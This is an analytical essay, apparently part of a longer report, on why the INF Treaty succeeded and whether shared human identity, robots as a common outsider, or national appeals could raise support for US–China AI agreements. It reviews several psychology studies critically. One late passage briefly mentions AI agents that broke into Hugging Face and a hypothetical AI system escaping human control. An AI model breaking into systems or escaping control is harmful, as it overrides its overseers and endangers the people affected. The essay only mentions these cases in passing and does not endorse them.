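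One group of scholars emphasizes changed perceptions. Robert English traces Gorbachev's policy to a generation of Soviet intellectuals who had come to see the West as a partner rather than a permanent enemy. Gorbachev argued that the Soviet Union could not be safe if the United States felt unsafe. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but Keren Yarhi-Milo found that his personal meetings with Gorbachev strongly influenced his view of Soviet intentions.

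The main argument for this view is that other leaders had faced similar problems and chosen differently. Reagan first proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981. Leonid Brezhnev's government rejected the idea, but Gorbachev accepted a version of it six years later. Matthew Evangelista has argued that Soviet physicists with contacts in the West influenced Gorbachev's arms control policy, including his decision to drop limits on Reagan's planned missile defences as a condition for progress on missiles.

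Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth defend an explanation based on economic need. By the mid-1980s, Soviet growth had been slowing for years while the military took a very large share of national income. The country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. They argue that these pressures had become much more severe by Gorbachev's time, and that many conservative officials and generals also accepted the need to reduce foreign commitments. In their view, new ideas about the West became popular because the old policy was no longer affordable.

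English replied that economic decline did not require any particular response. A different leader could have cut spending at home, or held on for years while the economy weakened. The treaty is also hard to explain by the need for money, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed. Any savings would have had to come later, from better relations and a slower arms race.

Military interest may explain more of the treaty's terms than economic need does. The American Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany from 1983 could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles the treaty covered could not reach most of the United States. Removing both was a good exchange for Moscow, even though it gave up more missiles. The Pershing deployment also makes the comparison with Brezhnev less convincing, because in 1981 the American missiles were not yet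 in place, and Soviet leaders could hope that protesters in Western Europe would keep them out without any Soviet concessions.

The order of events doesn't show whether Reagan's change of view caused the cooperation either. He publicly withdrew the phrase "evil empire" in Moscow in May 1988, five months after signing the INF Treaty. His private opinion of the Soviet Union had probably improved earlier, but that improvement may have been as much a result of successful cooperation as a cause of it. The most plausible account may be that economic decline made Soviet leaders look for a new policy and that Gorbachev's beliefs affected which one he chose. Even with memoirs and minutes from both sides, historians cannot say exactly how much each cause contributed.

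Inspectors could also verify the treaty by counting missiles, watching launchers being destroyed and monitoring factory gates, and no AI agreement yet has an equivalent. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Mueller, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Even two governments that trusted each other fairly well might refuse this, so the lack of an AI treaty is not evidence that national hostility is preventing one.

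### What a few known cases can establish

These cases are known because somebody issued a statement, signed a document or publicly refused to sign one. If identity works mainly by keeping officials from proposing cooperation, there would be no declaration to study, and these cases would make identity look less important than it is.

The cases can disprove claims that something never happens. Governments that describe AI as a contest, and that keep restricting each other's trade, have still agreed to talk about AI's dangers, so rivals don't need to become friends before they talk. The cases can also rule out a proposed cause that came too late, such as a change of image that followed the agreement it was supposed to explain.

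These cases cannot show how much identity matters in general. Interest explains most of the AI agreements somewhat better than identity does, but they were easy cases for it because none clearly required a government to give up a capability it wanted. A harder case would be a limit that benefited both countries but left the rival visibly closer to catching up. If leaders refused that limit even though inspectors could verify compliance and the rival's gain posed no military danger, identity would be a much stronger explanation. No government has publicly faced that choice over AI so far.

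## Whether a shared human identity increases support for cooperation

If citizens reject an AI agreement because it helps "them" more than "us", they might be more willing to accept it if they saw the rival country as part of "us". Americans and Chinese people already share an identity as humans. Some psychologists think AI could make people more aware of this shared identity by giving humanity an outsider to compare itself with.

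### One larger group

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model starts from the finding that people treat members of their own group better than outsiders. It predicts that if two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, their members will treat one another better.

In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues formed small groups and then brought them together in pairs. They used seating and other arrangements to make participants think of everyone present as one group, two groups or separate individuals. Favouritism fell among participants who saw one group or only individuals. Those who saw one group liked the former outsiders more, while those who saw only individuals liked their own former teammates less. An agreement with a rival depends on goodwill toward the rival, so telling people to see one another only as individuals might achieve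 little.

A wider identity can replace a narrower one or be added to it. Someone from Munich might feel European instead of German, or feel both, which psychologists call a dual identity. Replacement can provoke resistance because people value what makes their group distinct. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg found signs of this among humanities and science students at an Australian university. Students who thought of themselves only as members of the university favoured their own field more than students who had both the university and their field in mind. Asking people to identify as human instead of Chinese or American could provoke similar resistance, especially because humanity has no government or army to protect them.

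A dual identity has a different weakness. Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued that people tend to see their own group as the best example of the wider one. In their research with colleagues, Germans who considered Germans especially typical of Europeans tended to think less well of Poles. Similarly, an American who equates human values with American ones could conclude that China falls short of them. Xi Jinping often speaks of a "community with a shared future for mankind", and foreigners may take the phrase as a Chinese bid for leadership.

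### Robots as a common outsider

Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020), in *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, compare the possible effect of robots to the film *Independence Day*, in which people set aside their differences to fight off aliens. They report the research behind this idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). The first of that paper's six studies found that people who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation (a correlation of −.18 among 181 people). The other five studies were experiments.

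| People | What the researchers varied | Result when people had robots in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | An article saying that robots were taking jobs, or one calling them a fad | Anxious about 12% of the human groups listed, compared with 17% |
| 599 | Whether people rated a humanoid robot as well as human groups for roles such as doctor or son-in-law | Rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100 |
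| 729 | Whether an imaginary community included robots | Gave Black workers $1.29 less than white workers, compared with $4.67 less |
| 583 | A short essay about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast | No overall change on three measures of prejudice |
| 607 | A text about robots or one about differing preferences | Rated the human groups 5.2 points higher on the same scale |

Across the studies, the average reduction in prejudice was 0.26 standard deviations, a little smaller than the average favouritism toward insiders in the meta-analysis of cooperation experiments.

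Some of the reduction may come from the design of the studies. Participants who have just considered a robot as a son-in-law may rate every human higher without liking any of them more. In the last experiment, participants were asked, in the text about robots, to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which hints at the expected answer. The result from the imaginary community is harder to explain this way, because participants were dividing money among humans and did not have to say anything about prejudice. But the money was not real, and the bonuses averaged about $100, so the gap that shrank was small to begin with.

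The correlation in the first study has another problem. Before running their main analysis, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from that person's answers to correct for a general habit of giving high ratings. Suppose two people both rate their anxiety about four human groups at 2, but one rates robots at 7 and the other at 2. If the average includes the robot rating, it is 3 for the first person and 2 for the second. Subtracting it changes their anxiety about humans to −1 and 0, although they gave the same answers about humans. The adjustment can therefore create some of the negative correlation between anxiety about robots and anxiety about human groups.

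The last two experiments also tested whether a shared human identity explains the effect. In the final one, participants showed how close they felt to humanity by choosing from pairs of circles. The text about robots raised closeness by 0.65 steps on a six-step scale, and each step was associated with a 3.16-point improvement in ratings of other groups. Multiplying the two gives 2.05 points, or about 40 percent of the total effect of 5.19 points. Jackson and colleagues conclude that closeness to humanity fully explains the effect because what remained was no longer statistically significant (p = .07), but this estimate leaves more than half of the effect unexplained.

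None of the studies included a question about a foreign government. A person who becomes happier to have an immigrant doctor may still oppose sharing AI safety tests with China.

### When automation divides people

Other research has found that automation makes people less friendly to outsiders. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of them used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who thought automation harmed workers had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. The link persisted after the researchers accounted for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs. Jackson and colleagues found the opposite correlation, but among only 181 participants.

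The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes an experiment from the same project about a company that needed to cut costs. Participants chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrant workers when the company was automating their tasks than when it was restructuring. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, uses another survey experiment to argue that Americans generally like technology and so respond to the threat of automation by supporting policies against outsiders rather than against technology. Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, finds that people in six advanced economies who lose out from automation tend to blame migrants for their material worries.

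Not every experiment has found such a reaction. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports on three studies in which Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2018 arms race experiment, told people about the jobs that automation could eliminate. This information did not change their views on immigration or trade. People may hold such views too firmly for a short text to change them in either direction.

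A Chinese project closely repeated one of the original experiments and got the opposite result. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, adapted the articles about robots taking jobs or being a fad. Each of 400 participants then thought of a particular person from a group they did or did not belong to, and rated their willingness to help that person. The more threatening article reduced willingness to help the outsider from 4.26 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but made no difference to helping the insider. In another experiment, with 270 people, writing about the threat from robots again made participants less helpful. Anxiety about humanity's future explained this effect, but closeness to humanity did not.

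Xu and colleagues suggest that robots bring people together only when the threat is not obvious. This does not fit the original experiment very well, since its article also described robots taking jobs. Differences between American and Chinese participants, or between judging a category of people and helping one particular person, could matter as much. Participants may also have named outsiders they dislike for other reasons. The difference between the results for insiders and outsiders was only just statistically significant (p = .046), so this experiment needs repeating too.

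*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (2025), the published version, also uses a 2017 survey of 27,901 Europeans. People who felt more threatened by robots tended to live in countries with lower scores for charitable behaviour. Each country has only one score, so the analysis compares just 28 levels of charity, and richer countries scored much higher. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a person who feels threatened by robots becomes less generous.

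Jackson and colleagues also found evidence that automation can divide people. In data from 37 countries over 42 years, prejudice rose more where automation advanced faster, partly because unemployment rose too. They suggest that people unite when they see robots as a separate kind of being, as they might with a humanoid robot, but compete with one another when they see automation as an economic change, as they might with a self-service checkout.

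It is unclear which of these an advanced AI system would resemble. A system that escaped human control could threaten everyone without making people compete for jobs, which should encourage unity. But people would also ask who built it. The robots in these experiments had no nationality, whereas many people already think of AI systems as Chinese or American. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models, so a Chinese observer could see them as an American failure as easily as a danger to humanity.

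*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports three more recent experiments with 920 people, in which robots that seemed more capable of acting on their own made this ability seem less important to being human. AI might change what people think humans have in common, but this need not make them more cooperative. Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort*, describes research in which highly capable robots made people feel less in control of their lives and more favourable to clear social rankings. If people also wanted a clear ranking of countries, AI could strengthen their wish to stay ahead of a rival country.

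### Experience with AI

Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked whether people feel more human as they get to know AI. They distinguished experience, which involves some understanding of how AI works, from exposure to simple AI products. Among 806 Chinese participants, experience correlated with identification with humankind at .30, while exposure had almost no correlation with it. In a later sample of 981, people who expected AI to replace nearly all jobs also identified more with humankind.

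Wang and Peng's scoring method makes these results harder to interpret. They subtracted each person's identification with Chinese people from their identification with all humans. A person who scores 30 for humanity and 43 for China gets −13, and one who scores 30 and 38 gets −8. The second person's result is higher only because they feel less attached to China. The correlation could therefore mean that people who understand AI identify less with their nation, perhaps because of their education or work. About 30 percent of the first sample had studied AI or a related subject.

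In a smaller comparison of 90 Chinese and 87 American participants, Wang and Peng used the score for humanity alone. Experience with AI still correlated with it, at .36 in China and .71 in the United States. Using this score avoids the problem with subtraction but introduces another, because people who tend to give high ratings would score high on both questionnaires. Each person in these data was also measured only once, so people who already cared about humanity may have taken more interest in AI.

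Wang and Peng changed their scoring because of the pandemic. In their unpublished surveys, average identification with Chinese people rose from 37.9 in January 2020 to 41.4 in June, on a scale from 9 to 45, while identification with all humans did not change significantly. Spaniards also became more fused with their country that year. COVID-19 threatened people everywhere, as a dangerous AI system might, yet it seems to have strengthened national attachments more than a shared human one, perhaps partly because national governments closed the borders, set the rules and bought the vaccines.

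### From caring about humanity to accepting an agreement

These scores come from the Identification With All Humanity questionnaire, which Sam McFarland and two colleagues published in 2012. Respondents rate how much they "feel a part of, feel love toward, have concern for" their community, their country and all humans everywhere. According to Wang and Peng, people who identify more with humanity are more concerned about global poverty, more committed to human rights, more supportive of international charities and less ethnocentric.

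Supporting an AI agreement, unlike donating to famine relief, can mean trusting a foreign army or giving up a technological lead. Someone can care deeply about Chinese people and still expect the Chinese government to break its promises. Concern for humanity could also lead someone to reject an agreement that leaves out the most dangerous systems.

Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested something closer to an agreement in an experiment published in 2011. People in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States divided real money between themselves, a local fund and a fund shared with people in other countries. Those who identified more with the world as a whole gave more to the international fund, even after the researchers accounted for how much they expected others to give. This matters because people might give only because they expect something back, which takes trust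 but not a wider identity. But the participants could not use the money against one another, and nobody asked them to let a named rival catch up.

Lukas Reinhardt and Harvey Whitehouse proposed in 2024 that people can also fuse with humanity in the same ways they fuse with smaller groups, through a belief in shared ancestry or through intense experiences that people have in common, such as motherhood. In their research with Americans, a talk about how all humans are related strengthened feelings of oneness with humanity. If fusion with humanity works like fusion with a nation, people fused with humanity should be willing to make sacrifices for it, perhaps including a slower national AI programme. They might also support harsh measures against a country that they think endangers everyone by refusing limits on AI.

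Support for an agreement is a separate outcome that researchers would have to measure directly. Lundgren and Tallberg could start by reporting separate results for people who consider themselves citizens of the world, but this would not address the harder question of whether people would support a deal with a particular rival.

### Appealing to the nation instead

An advocate can argue for an AI agreement without weakening national identity. They could tell Americans that it would protect American hospitals and power grids from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, instead of saying that it would protect humanity. Someone who cares mainly about the United States could accept this argument without feeling any closer to China. The argument also fits the secure-base research, in which people fused with their group were more willing to cooperate when they thought the group would benefit.

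Environmental politics provides some evidence that national appeals can work. In experiments that Christopher Wolsko and colleagues published in 2016, American conservatives became more favourable to protecting the environment after reading a message that presented it as patriotic. A message about compassion and fairness did not have this effect on them. However, the patriotic message also mentioned respect for authority and the purity of nature, so patriotism may not have caused the effect. Protecting American landscapes is also easier to present as patriotic than signing a treaty with a rival.

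The 2018 arms race experiment tested a nationalist message and one about common humanity, and neither clearly changed support for cooperation with China. But the nationalist message called for more spending to stay ahead, so the experiment did not compare two arguments for safety. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

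| Group | Share of the public | Change in support after a message about humanity | Change in support after a message about the nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who identify strongly with humanity | 40% | +8 points | +2 points |
| Everyone else | 60% | −5 points | +4 points |
| Average | 100% | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

The message about humanity seems to have no effect overall, although it persuades one group and annoys the other. An advocate could use it with an audience that already feels part of humanity, as the pope does when he speaks to Catholics around the world. The message about the nation would be better before a national vote.

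A fair test would have to give both messages the same facts. If only the national message mentions damage to American hospitals, people may respond to the danger to themselves rather than to their identity as Americans. Researchers could describe the same accident to everyone and vary only whether the text uses "we Americans", "we humans" or neither. They would also need to ask separately about an agreement with China and about a faster American programme, since a reader who fears for the nation could support either.

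National appeals carry a further risk because people in the rival country can hear them too. A senator who tells voters that a treaty will keep America ahead may win their support but also convince Chinese officials that the treaty is a trap. Researchers could test for this effect by also showing each American message to a Chinese sample and asking whether China should sign.
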